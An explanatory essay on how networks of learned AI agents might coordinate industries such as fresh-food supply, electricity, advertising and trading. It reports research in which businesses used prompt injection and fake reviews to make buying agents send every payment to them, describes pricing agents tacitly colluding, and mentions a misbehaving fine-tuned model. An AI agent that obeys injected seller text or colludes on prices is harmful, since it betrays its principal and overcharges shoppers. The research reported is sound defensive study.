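# Automating Whole Industries with Networks of Learned Agents

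## What coordinating an industry involves

Coordinating an industry means settling who makes what, when, for whom and at what price. An industry, or sector, is all the firms that supply one kind of good or service, and the links between them. Today buyers, planners, brokers, dispatchers and shop managers do most of the coordinating, with a good deal of help from software. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have proposed that software agents could take over parts of this work. With machine learning, networks of trained agents belonging to many firms might go further and coordinate a whole industry by dealing with each other directly, with little human involvement.

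Supplying fresh food to a city's shops is a good example because the food rots. On an ordinary day, growers decide what to plant and pick, and supermarket buyers decide what to buy and from whom. Hauliers decide which loads share a lorry, and depot managers decide how much to hold. Store managers decide how much to put on the shelf, what to charge and, by evening, what to mark down or throw away. These choices affect one another. Lettuce that a grower cuts this morning needs a lorry tonight, and the lorry needs a free bay at the depot. If a shop halves the price of yesterday's lettuce at four o'clock, it will sell less of today's at full price and should order less for tomorrow. Most AI research on inventory deals with single products, according to *Agentic AI Framework for Smart Inventory Replenishment* (2025), and perishable goods add problems of expiry, priority and pricing.

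The decisions also matter for very different lengths of time. A markdown on a punnet of strawberries matters for a few hours. Ali Capper, an apple grower who chairs British Apples and Pears, told the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee in *Fairness in the Food Supply Chain* (2024) that planting an orchard means thinking in ten-year cycles, because trees she orders now will arrive in two years and reach full production in six.

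Malone and Crowston (1994), in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, define coordination broadly as managing dependencies between activities. They sort dependencies by kind, and the food example contains all the main ones. Two shops may want space on the same lorry (a shared resource). Packing cannot start until picking ends (a prerequisite). The packed lettuce has to travel or wait in a cold store (a transfer), and it has to arrive in crates that the shop can handle (usability). The lorry and the crew that unloads it must be at the dock at the same time. Keeping every shop in the chain in salad all week takes hundreds of smaller jobs that only make sense together.

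There are usually several ways to manage a dependency. Malone and Crowston's example was three workers who need the same machine, and the options are much the same when shops need the same lorry. The haulier can serve whoever asks first, give each shop a fixed slot, let a manager choose, or sell the space to the highest bidder. "Automating coordination" therefore covers several tasks. An agent that bids for lorry space needs different information from one that allots it, and the two can go wrong in different ways.

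### Four forms of coordination

Prices are the most decentralised form of coordination. In a wholesale tomato market, shops make bids and growers make offers based on things that mostly only they know, such as an empty shelf, a full cold store or a frosted field. Each trader decides for itself, and together their decisions produce a price and a set of trades. If frost ruins part of the Spanish crop, the price rises, shops buy fewer tomatoes and growers elsewhere send more, and hardly anyone in the chain needs to know about the frost. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this property of prices famous. Traders' decisions tend to leave out anything that has no price. Capper recalled a supermarket buyer telling her that South African Gala apples cost 10p a kilo less than hers, and she said retailers had no interest in discussing the water or carbon footprint.

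A negotiated contract fixes terms between two named parties for a set period. Each side brings a forecast of costs and volumes and a sense of its alternatives. Together, though seldom as equals, they agree on a price, a quantity, a quality standard and a delivery schedule. According to Capper, British apple growers negotiate once a year, mostly for a price that holds for twelve months. About half of the retailers now want to settle in February, before anyone knows the size of the crop, and the rest between August and mid-October, when most of it is already in storage. She reported that growers' costs rose by 30% over two years, while what the market paid them rose by 8%. Capper speaks for the growers, and retailers might give a different account, but a fixed price leaves the risk with whichever side's costs change. Negotiating these contracts is a transaction cost, meaning the cost of finding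 a trading partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them.

Inside a firm, a manager can give an order instead of bargaining over each delivery. Dominic Morrey, Tesco's commercial director for fresh food, told the House of Lords Horticultural Sector Committee that his post covers fruit, vegetables, meat, fish, bakery, dairy and ready meals. In such a firm, staff send sales figures, stock counts and budgets up to a manager or planner, who decides what to do and sends instructions down, such as how much lettuce to deliver to a depot by six. Malone and Crowston observed that when dealing in a market involves heavy legal and accounting work, it may cost less to do the job inside one firm, which is roughly Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms exist. But managers sometimes draw staff and money away from better uses to build up their own power.

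Shared standards with real-time control are easy to overlook, because when they work nobody has to decide very much. A trade body or a dominant firm sets the standards in advance, such as crate sizes, barcodes and the temperature range for a chilled lorry. Controllers, which may be people or software, then work within those standards minute by minute, using scans, temperatures and lorry positions to change a route, cool a trailer or trigger an automatic reorder. Fresh food is hard to coordinate this way. Afresh (2026), which sells ordering software to grocers, calls fresh departments the hardest in the store, with loose produce that has no barcodes and meat that varies in weight. Agents also need standards of their own. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points to two early ones, Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol, which give agents common formats for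 dealing with each other and with outside tools.

A single apple may pass through all four forms on its way to a shop. Which mix works best depends partly on how much effort messages take. In one bidding scheme that Malone and Crowston describe, a client announces a job to every possible supplier, the interested ones reply with bids, and the client sends an award to the winner. A depot that offers one load to ten hauliers this way may need ten announcements, ten bids and an award, or 21 messages in all. A dispatcher who already knows where every lorry is needs to send only one, plus any messages needed to keep that knowledge current. In formal models by Malone and Smith, which the survey summarises, central schemes also took less effort to coordinate than decentralised markets, but they were more vulnerable when a processor failed. The models leave out much of what happens in real organisations,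 but they suggest that easy messaging between agents would make bidding practical where it is now too much trouble. It would not make a single central planner less vulnerable to failure.

### What a learned agent is

A learned agent is software that takes actions towards a goal and whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from written rules. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Malone and Crowston wrote that people's motives are complicated, whereas a programmer usually has complete control of a program module's incentives and can describe them easily. That distinction was fair for software that people wrote line by line, but it does not hold for learned agents.

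An order for lettuce shows the difference. Suppose a shop's written rule is to bring its supply up to 120 crates:

order = 120 − crates in stock − crates already on the way

With 40 in stock and 30 on the way, the rule gives 50. Anyone can check the sum and see that the rule has no term for a heatwave. *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (2023), which classifies systems built from several language-model agents, uses "static" for the lowest level of autonomy, where behaviour depends heavily on the designers' rules. A learned agent with the same stock figures, a weather forecast, last year's sales and an email from the grower might order 57, which may well be better. But the agent can differ from the rule in three ways that people often treat as one.

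It is opaque, because nobody can read the reasons for 57 off its parameters, the numbers that training has set. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the language models underneath current agents have hundreds of billions of parameters, and that their abilities emerged from training to predict the next word. Developers then train the model further to steer its behaviour. Hadfield and Koh compare the result to an incomplete contract, since no designer can specify what the agent should do in every case, so nobody can be sure exactly what goal it pursues. They cite a model that researchers trained to write security flaws into code, which then also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin.

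A language model is probabilistic, so the same input can give different outputs. It computes a probability for each possible next word and usually draws from those probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely one, so two runs on identical figures might end in 57 and 52.

It may also be adaptive, changing its behaviour with new data or in response to other agents.

These properties can occur separately. A neural network that forecasts demand can be opaque and still give the same forecast every time. A rule that breaks ties by tossing a coin is probabilistic but easy to read, and a rule that resets the 120 each week from average sales is adaptive but also easy to read. A remedy for one property may therefore leave another unchanged. A shop could reduce the randomness by running its agent ten times and averaging the orders, but it would understand the agent no better. Adaptation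 causes a separate difficulty when many agents interact. Tomašev and colleagues note that each agent's behaviour can alter the conditions the others face, and no single party may be able to see the state of the whole system. This limits what testing one agent alone can establish.

### Tasks, firms and the links between them

Progress on individual tasks is easy to mistake for progress on automating an industry. Afresh, a vendor, claims in a press release that store staff follow its ordering recommendations more than 95% of the time. Even if the figure is accurate, it describes one task, and staff can still refuse the recommendations.

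Automating a grocery firm would mean handing agents the planning that connects its tasks, from purchasing to evening markdowns. Grocers seem to be some way from that. Wells (2026), in *Are grocers making smart investments in back-end AI?*, reported that experts advise grocers to relieve immediate operational problems through technology partners while preparing for agent-run operations.

Links between firms differ again because each end has a different principal. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) reports that Walmart uses a negotiating agent from Pactum, which says the retailer has used it to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. Fully automating such a link would also require an agent at the supplier's end. *Will bots take over the supply chain?* (Xu, Mak and Brintrup, 2021) reviewed 132 studies of software agents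 for supply chains, the earliest from 1993, and found that industry had been slow to adopt them. The usual explanations were immature technology, difficulty connecting agents to existing information systems, and lack of trust in AI. The technology has improved a lot since then, but connecting different companies' systems and getting one company to rely on another's agent are harder for a single firm to solve alone.

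Sector-wide automation would require agents to make the routine decisions at every important link in the supply chain, from seed orders to retail markdowns, without a person approving each one. They would need authority to make binding commitments for the businesses they represent, and usable records from small firms as well as large ones. Lizzie Wilson of the National Pig Association told the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee that some pig farmers had sold on only a handshake or an email thread. Agents would also have to cope with lost capacity. In the years after October 2020, Covid restrictions and the loss of migrant workers slowed British abattoirs. As many as 200,000 pigs were backed up on farms at one time, by Wilson's account, and about 60,000 healthy animals were culled. Better coordination could not have replaced the missing workers, but it might have spread the loss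 more evenly between farmers and processors.

Coordinating farming with agents does not require robots in the fields. A growers' representative told the UK Parliament that people pick most British fruit and vegetables by hand. They could keep doing this while agents decided which field to pick and when. It is hard to say how far any sector has moved toward this kind of coordination, partly because existing scales of autonomy do not fit supply chains run by AI agents, according to *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026).

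### How groups of agents fail

Competent agents can still produce bad results together. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on whether the agents share a goal and whether their cooperation is desirable.

Agents miscoordinate when they have the same goal but cannot fit their actions together. Suppose a supermarket chain uses one agent to order strawberries and another to price them, and both detect a glut on Tuesday. The ordering agent cancels most of Wednesday's delivery, and the pricing agent halves the price. Either response alone would have cleared the glut, but together they leave the shelves empty by Wednesday noon. Hammond and colleagues deliberately produced a similar clash by training two models on opposite driving conventions, one to pull right for an ambulance and the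 other to pull left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. This shows that training suited to each agent's own setting can make a pair perform worse. It doesn't show how often this would happen in a real supply chain, because the experimenters built in the clash and used versions of GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

Conflict here means any case in which agents with partly different goals reach one outcome when another available outcome would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. In an egg shortage, each supermarket's agent might order double from every packer and plan to cancel the surplus later. Packers then cannot tell real demand from padding, eggs pile up in the wrong depots, and every chain may do worse than if all had ordered what they needed, even though no agent has malfunctioned. Hammond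 and colleagues cite simulations from 2024 in which 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake, and even the most advanced avoided collapse in only 54% of cases. Current models might well do better, but the incentive to take too much would remain because it comes from the situation.

Collusion is unwanted cooperation, usually at a third party's expense. If the pricing agents of two supermarkets each learn that the other will match a cut in the price of milk the next morning, both may stop cutting. Shoppers then pay more, although neither firm asked for this and the agents never exchanged a message.

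Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, where the agents' goals are at odds with the result people want and more capable agents may make matters worse.

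## Industries that software already coordinates in part

Electricity supply, online advertising, share trading and warehouse robotics already depend on software for much of their coordination. Some of this software applies fixed rules, and some uses optimisation, searching for the best way to meet a goal within limits that people have specified along with the goal. Learned models mostly supply predictions, such as how much power a city will use ten minutes from now. The mix of rules, predictions and human judgement varies a good deal by industry.

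### Electricity dispatch

Supply and demand on a power grid must match from second to second, so a central operator tells power plants how much to generate, a process called dispatch. In most of Texas the operator is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which handles about 1,250 generating units and serves more than 27 million customers, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

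ERCOT's *Real-Time Market Operations* (2025), a training course, describes how software sets the output of power plants. The firm that represents a plant submits an offer curve, which gives its asking price for each level of output. Every few seconds it also reports how far the plant can raise or lower its output. Software works out which power lines would overload if a piece of equipment failed. An optimisation program then looks for the cheapest set of outputs that meets demand within all these limits, and every five minutes it issues an output target for each plant and a set of prices.

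Suppose demand is 150 MW. Plant A offers 100 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour and plant B offers 100 MW at $50. A runs fully, B supplies the other 50 MW, and the price is $50, because one more megawatt would have to come from B. Both plants receive $50. The power costs $4,500 an hour at the offered prices, and it takes one line to show that no other schedule is cheaper. If A produces *a* megawatts, B must produce 150 − *a*, so

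cost = 20*a* + 50(150 − *a*) = 7,500 − 30*a*

Each extra megawatt from plant A saves $30, and A cannot produce more than 100 megawatts. Operators can therefore check the result without trusting the program that produced it. They add up the outputs, compare each with its limit, and see whether moving a megawatt from one plant to another would save money. On a real grid, a computer has to run the same kinds of tests.

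Physical limits can make a correct price look odd. Suppose demand is only 90 MW, which A could supply alone at $20. If A is now running at 60 MW and can add only 20 MW in the next five minutes, B has to supply the last 10 MW, and the price is $50. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., describes in its *SCED Overview* how a more expensive but more flexible plant sets the price in this way.

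Learned models supply inputs to the optimisation. Baizman (2019), in *Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing*, explains that PJM's dispatch program takes its demand forecast from a neural network, which updates it every five minutes. The program runs every three minutes, looks ten minutes ahead and needs about 70 seconds to solve. Dispatchers can adjust the forecast, and they approve a solution about every five minutes. They judge solutions mostly from experience, looking for unusually high or low values and for prices that do not fit grid conditions. These details are seven years old, but PS-Wiki's *Real Time Energy Market* (2025) quotes a later edition of PJM's manual that describes the same kind of least-cost program.

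The weak point is the input data. If demand is forecast at 150 MW but turns out to be 160 MW, the schedule passes every check and is still 10 MW short. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from faulty inputs to the dispatch program, and that some could go unnoticed for more than six months. It is building a detection tool that relies partly on machine learning.

ERCOT corrects small imbalances with a separate control program that runs every four seconds to hold the grid's frequency near 60 Hz. If the frequency falls to 59.70 Hz, relays act within half a second to disconnect customers who have agreed in advance to be disconnected for payment. If dispatch itself fails, PJM's *Real-time Dispatch* (2022), part of its tariff, requires that either the last approved solution stay in force or staff dispatch the system by hand.

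The operator also has to guard against local monopolies, because a plant that is the only one able to relieve an overloaded line could ask for almost any price. ERCOT therefore runs its program twice in each cycle. The first run produces a reference price, and before the second run the software caps offers at that price or at a preset limit, whichever is higher. The caps address local monopoly but would not by themselves stop pricing algorithms from learning to keep prices high together.

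### Advertising auctions

Many of the adverts on a web page come from auctions held while the page loads. The publisher's software sends an exchange a request in a standard format, usually OpenRTB, that gives the size of the space and some facts about the page and the viewer. Bidding programs have roughly a tenth of a second to reply. The exchange applies a written rule, typically that the highest eligible bid wins, and the winner's advert appears.

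The learned models are in the bidding programs. Suppose a shoe shop makes $40 on each sale, and its model estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that showing this viewer the advert will lead to a sale. The advertising space is then worth 0.4 cents to the shop, or $4 per thousand showings. If the winner pays its own bid, another model may estimate how far below 0.4 cents the shop can bid and still win. Hand-written optimisation code spreads the budget over the day. People choose the budget and the audience, and publishers decide which advertisers to block.

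Predictions affect the outcome much more directly in online advertising than in dispatch, and nobody reviews individual bids. Advertisers accept this because a bad bid costs a fraction of a cent and clicks come back within minutes. Sales are harder to learn from because the viewer might have bought the product anyway, so an advertiser can get quick feedback and still train its model on the wrong outcome.

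### Share trading

A stock exchange's matching software follows a short set of rules, ranking orders by price and then, usually, by time of arrival. If two sellers each offer 300 shares at $10.02 and a buyer wants 400 at that price, the earlier seller sells all 300 and the later one sells 100. Anyone with the full record of orders can replay the matching and get the same trades.

In stock markets, most of the prediction happens inside trading firms. A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares would push the price down if it offered them all at once, so its broker's software splits the order into small pieces and spreads them over hours or days. Hand-written optimisation code can set the schedule, using learned models' forecasts of how many shares will trade and which way the price may move. Other firms use similar forecasts to set the prices at which they offer to buy and sell. People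 still set risk limits and write the exchange's rules, and at many funds they also choose the investments.

The replay shows that a trade followed the rules, but not that $10.02 was a sensible price. Unlike in dispatch, no program calculates the best outcome for the whole market. Exchanges rely on automatic pauses when prices move too far. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally stops trading for 15 minutes, under rules that regulators tightened after the flash crash of 2010.

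### Warehouse and vehicle fleets

Coordinating warehouse robots is simpler in one respect, because a single firm owns them all. At Amazon, a central coordinator gives each robot a task, such as carrying a shelf of goods to a workstation. The robots then need routes that do not block one another. In prioritised planning, a standard method, the software plans the first robot's route, then the second's around it, and so on. Hand-written methods of this kind often do well with simplified robots but are hard to scale once the model includes realistic movement, according to *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics.

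The company has hundreds of thousands of robots, and it trained four kinds of model on records of their movements. It then tested how well each model predicted 60 seconds of movement, using a week of data from seven warehouse floors that it had kept out of training. The best model overall used mainly information about each robot's nearest neighbours. Its predicted paths were off by 8.7 metres on average, after an adjustment for timing, and its estimate of the share of time robots lost to congestion was off by 3.4%. A model that took the whole floor as an image had nine times as many parameters, and its congestion estimate was off by 187%.

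Good local information seems to matter more than a view of the whole floor, at least for prediction. Amazon hopes to use the models for routing and rescheduling, but these tests did not measure whether the warehouses moved more goods. People still do much of the work at the workstations and deal with dropped items and broken robots.

Fleets on public roads have less control over their surroundings. A ride-hailing company typically uses learned models to predict travel times and demand, and an optimisation program to pair riders with nearby drivers, who may refuse the job. A robotaxi fleet has no drivers to refuse jobs, but it still needs remote staff when cars get stuck, and sometimes several have stalled at once.

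### What these industries share

All four have features that make coordination by software easier.

| | Electricity | Advertising | Shares | Warehouse robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard product | Power at a given place and time | One showing of an advert | Identical shares in a company | One trip with a shelf or package |
| Narrow messages | Offer curve, output target | Bid request, bid | Order to buy or sell | Task and destination |
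| Fast feedback | Seconds | Minutes for clicks, longer for sales | Milliseconds | Seconds |
| Central rule-setter | Grid operator, under a regulator | Advertising exchange | Stock exchange, under a regulator | Warehouse owner |
| Procedure for failure | Keep the last schedule or dispatch by hand | Ignore late bids, show a fallback advert | Pause trading | Stop the robots and send staff |

Most industries have some of the features that make coordination by software easier, such as standard products, fixed data formats and fast feedback. Tinned tomatoes are a standard product, and large retailers already exchange orders and invoices in fixed formats. Fresh food has fewer of these features, since lettuces vary from field to field and some pig farmers have sold their animals without a written contract. Feedback is slow in much of farming and manufacturing, and an apple grower waits years to find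 out whether the trees were a good choice.

Language models could make up for some of the missing standards. An agent can read an email from a grower, recognize that "about forty boxes, bit small this week" is an offer, and enter it in an ordering system. That would let many small firms trade through these systems even though they never adopted the formats larger firms use. But free text is harder to check than a message in a fixed format, because a program can test a price and a quantity against set limits much more easily than it can test a promise to "do our best on volume".

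Most industries lack a central rule-setter and an agreed procedure for failure, and these are the features that better models seem least able to supply. ERCOT may charge a plant's representative if output strays from its target by more than 5% or 5 MW, whichever is greater. A plant producing 57 MW against a target of 50 MW would normally be liable, but if the grid's frequency is more than 0.05 Hz low at the time, the extra power helps and ERCOT waives the charge. A rule this precise depends on a meter at every plant and an operator with authority over all of them. No equivalent body can decide which competing supermarkets will go short of eggs, or whose pigs an abattoir will take first when it loses half its staff. Firms could create one, but they would have to give up some control of their business, and competition authorities would want to check what else the firms were agreeing on.

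### How far language-model agents have spread

The best recent adoption figures come from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents from firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their firms were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller firms the share stayed at 22%. Across firms of all sizes, 37% of respondents said AI had at least some effect on their firms' earnings, about the same as the year before.

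The survey does not show that agents make no money, because its earnings question covered every use of AI and the growth in agents was confined to large firms. Respondents also decided for themselves what counts as "scaling". Still, an increase of 13 percentage points among large firms with no visible change in the earnings figure suggests that any financial gains have so far been narrow or slow to arrive.

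Few respondents reported agents at scale in the functions closest to industrial coordination. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, which breaks down the same survey, puts the share at 12% for IT, 5% for supply chain and inventory management, and 3% for manufacturing. It gives no separate figure for procurement. The logistics evidence is also thin, because the category had only 61 respondents and includes travel. Tinkoff and colleagues found that technology firms and media and telecoms firms were the most likely to report scaling agents within functions, but the media and telecoms group had 79 respondents, and respondents were not asked whether agents were running telephone networks. Supply chain management was among the functions where respondents most often credited AI with cutting costs, though that question again covered all kinds of AI.

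Vendors describe faster progress. In procurement, Pactum has made such a claim about Walmart's negotiations with thousands of suppliers. A case in the electricity industry is more detailed because both the customer and the vendor have written about it. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan described a pilot at the California Independent System Operator in which a language-model system would flag problems in requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. The system would advise operators, who would make the final decisions.

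Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which built the system, later wrote in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that it was in daily use. By this account, a program called an orchestrator divides the work among several agents, which check more than 500 requests each night in under eight minutes. Reviewers see the evidence and make the decisions, and the agents have no authority to dispatch a power plant. Reviewing a day's requests used to take about 40 hours of staff time. The article does not give the current figure or the share of bad requests that the agents miss, so the saving is hard to judge.

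Other utilities seem cautious for a related reason. In October, Wilden (2026) reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit were limiting wider use of AI. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

Uneven adoption may cause problems too. RAND, a US research institute, ran thousands of simulations of a power grid, gradually increasing the number of operators with AI. Its *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that the grid's overall performance began to slip because operators without AI struggled to understand and respond to the others' unexpected moves. Real operators might adapt or agree on new rules. But large firms are adopting agents much faster than small ones, so many supply chains are likely to go through a long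 period in which only some members have agents.

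## Agents that buy, sell and set prices

A purchase is the smallest unit of coordination between two firms. To run an industry through prices, agents must handle millions of purchases without a person reviewing each one, and the resulting prices must reflect what people want and what is scarce. The evidence on whether they can do this comes from simulated markets and a few small trials with real money.

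### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a café in Leeds needs lettuce for the weekend, and both the café and the local wholesalers use agents. The owner asks the café's agent for twelve crates by seven on Friday morning, at no more than £9 a crate. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of request as handing over a whole task, which may involve planning and negotiation. The owner has not mentioned that nine crates would do, or that lettuce from one farm went brown in a day last month, so the agent has to guess at whatever is missing.

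A buying agent searches a directory of sellers and compares the likely ones by messaging them. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, point out that a business may not list everything it can supply on its website, so customers would have to phone to find out. An agent could ask thirty wholesalers the same question at little cost, which is one reason to expect transaction costs to fall.

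Suppose the café and the wholesaler use agents to haggle over the lettuce, which is worth £9 a crate to the café and costs the wholesaler £7. Any price in between benefits both. Hadfield and Koh note that a principal often does better with a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal. It is hard to find a person with exactly the right degree of indifference, but an owner may be able to set it in software. If the café's agent won't pay more than £7.50 and the wholesaler's won't take less than £8.50, there is no sale, and the two businesses together lose £2 a crate. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom in which principals on both sides make their agents tougher and lose gains like these.

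If the agents agree, the wholesaler's agent sends a formal proposal listing items and prices, and the café's agent accepts it by paying. On Friday a driver delivers the crates, and the lettuce in two of them is brown. The agents can exchange photographs and arrange a refund. But if the wholesaler's agent claims the lettuce was fine when it left, settling the dispute requires a temperature record from the lorry and a rule about who bears the loss. The market Bansal and colleagues simulated ends at payment, though they designed it so that researchers could add refunds and reviews later.

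### Protocols for messages and payments

Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol cover only some of these steps. Bansal and colleagues listed the main protocols, or shared formats, in October 2025.

| Protocol | Backer | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic | How an agent uses an outside tool or data source, such as a stock list |
| Agent2Agent | Google | How two agents send each other messages directly |
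| Agent Communication Protocol | IBM | The same, in a lighter form built on ordinary web requests |
| Agent Network Protocol | An open project with support from a web-standards community group | How agents communicate securely without a central operator |
| Agent Payment Protocol (AP2) | Google, with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal | How an agent starts a payment, using digitally signed "mandates" |

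Payment standards are still changing. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* reports that in April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for login and identity standards, announced two working groups on agent payments in collaboration with Google and Mastercard. A signed mandate could help prove that the café authorised its agent to spend £108, but it would not show that the lettuce was worth that much or arrived in good condition.

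An agent also needs permission to enter a market. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Perplexity, an AI company, from using its shopping agent on Amazon, after allegations that it had accessed the site unlawfully. LaMontagne describes how researchers at MIT distinguish "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers, from "bring-your-own" agents, which customers control and can take from one platform to another. Bowling-shoe agents are convenient but may never show a rival's product, even when it would suit the customer better. If most cafés borrowed their agents from one large wholesale platform, the platform's preferences could affect what all of them bought.

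### When agents' choices differ from what people want

A buyer's instructions to an agent leave gaps, as a designer's do, and Hadfield and Koh distinguish two resulting harms. First, a café's agent may buy the wrong goods at the going price, just as the owner might by mistake. Second, if many agents make mistakes, total demand changes and prices stop reflecting what people want. A grower who takes a high lettuce price as a sign of demand may then plant too much.

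The price distortion disappears under two conditions. Each buyer must be too small to affect the price alone, and the agents' errors must be independent and average zero. Suppose *n* cafés each want *d* crates, and each agent's order is wrong by a random amount with a typical size (standard deviation) of *s*. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the typical error in the total is only *s*√*n*, while the total itself is *nd*:

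error as a share of total orders = *s*√*n* / *nd* = *s* / (*d*√*n*)

If the cafés want 12 crates each and a typical error is 3 crates, the total is off by about 2.5% with 100 cafés and 0.25% with 10,000. Suppose that every agent also orders one crate too many, perhaps because they all come from a platform that earns a commission on each crate. With 10,000 cafés, that adds 10,000 crates to a true demand of 120,000, or about 8%, and adding more cafés does not reduce the percentage. A single supermarket chain that wanted 40,000 crates would also add 10,000 if its agent ordered 25% too many.

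Even when agents' errors cancel out and leave the market price unaffected, they can still hurt individual buyers. A café that receives fifteen crates instead of twelve has three to throw away. But errors can also benefit buyers overall. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 model in which agents' distorted choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off, even after counting the mistakes.

Errors in how AI agents represent people seem to matter most when a choice has many aspects, as in picking a long-term supplier. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI agents search an unlimited pool of possible partners on people's behalf. When enough characteristics matter, even small errors in representing people make the result worse than meeting just two candidates in person.

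### Magentic Marketplace

Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market to measure how well agents buy. In the larger version, 100 customer agents dealt with the agents of 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extra features, such as outdoor seating. Customer agents did not know at first which businesses could meet the request, and business agents did not know the customers' budgets. The score for each purchase was

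utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every item and feature the customer wanted, and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. If a customer wants a plate of flautas, which costs $10 on average, at a restaurant with live music, the value is $20. Buying the plate for $9 at a restaurant with live music scores 20 − 9 = 11, while buying it for $8 at one without music scores 0 − 8 = −8. Total consumer welfare is the sum of the scores.

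GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare when the search tool returned the three best matches for each request. Results were worse with an ordinary text search, but the leading commercial models still beat a rule of picking the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. That rule was a weak baseline because it ignored features such as live music, and a meal without them had no value but still cost money.

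The agents did worse when they had more options. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The experimenters ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which probably hurt its results. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many were available. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew but did no better. An agent that can easily question thirty wholesalers may therefore still not find the best one.

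Agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted it in 60% to 100% of cases, and rarely or never accepted a third. This is harmless if the offers are equally good. But if customers' agents rarely wait for a second offer, a wholesaler gains more from answering faster than from growing better lettuce or cutting its price. A market might remove much of the advantage of answering first by holding all offers until a deadline and releasing them together, since the leading models showed little bias towards the business listed first in search results.

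Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses cheat in their descriptions with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, and prompt injection. Prompt injection is text written to look like an instruction to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these tricks, but GPT-4o and two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the cheating business after a prompt injection. Yet Sonnet 4.5 shopped poorly in some tests, where it was one of the two models that accepted the first offer every time.

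The customers were invented and the agents did not learn from one purchase to the next, so the market had no repeat business or reputations. All the models date from 2025 or earlier and much stronger ones are now available, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. A market that rewards speed would still be a problem with any model that stops looking early.

### Trials with real money

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether a somewhat stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, could trade real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents haggled for a week in a chat channel. Each agent had $100 to spend and needed no approval for its deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees handed over the goods afterwards. Participants mostly rated the deals as fair, and 46% said they would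 pay for such a service.

Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of the market, and in two of them it gave about half the participants a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

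People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06, against 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. A small grower whose agent negotiates with a supermarket's stronger agent might lose a little on every delivery and be unable to tell from the deals themselves.

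One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Matching his taste this closely is impressive because the agents relied on interviews that lasted less than ten minutes. The purchase also illustrates the preference gap, because he presumably did not need a second snowboard.

Running a shop for months is harder for an agent than haggling for a week. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents in real businesses, put a Claude agent named Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, according to *Project Vend*, Willison's blog post about the first phase. Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

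In a second phase, Anthropic moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It also gave the agent better tools, including a stock system that showed what each item had cost, and prompted it to check prices and delivery times before quoting. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks then largely disappeared. It is hard to say how much the stronger models contributed, because the tools and procedures changed too, and employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

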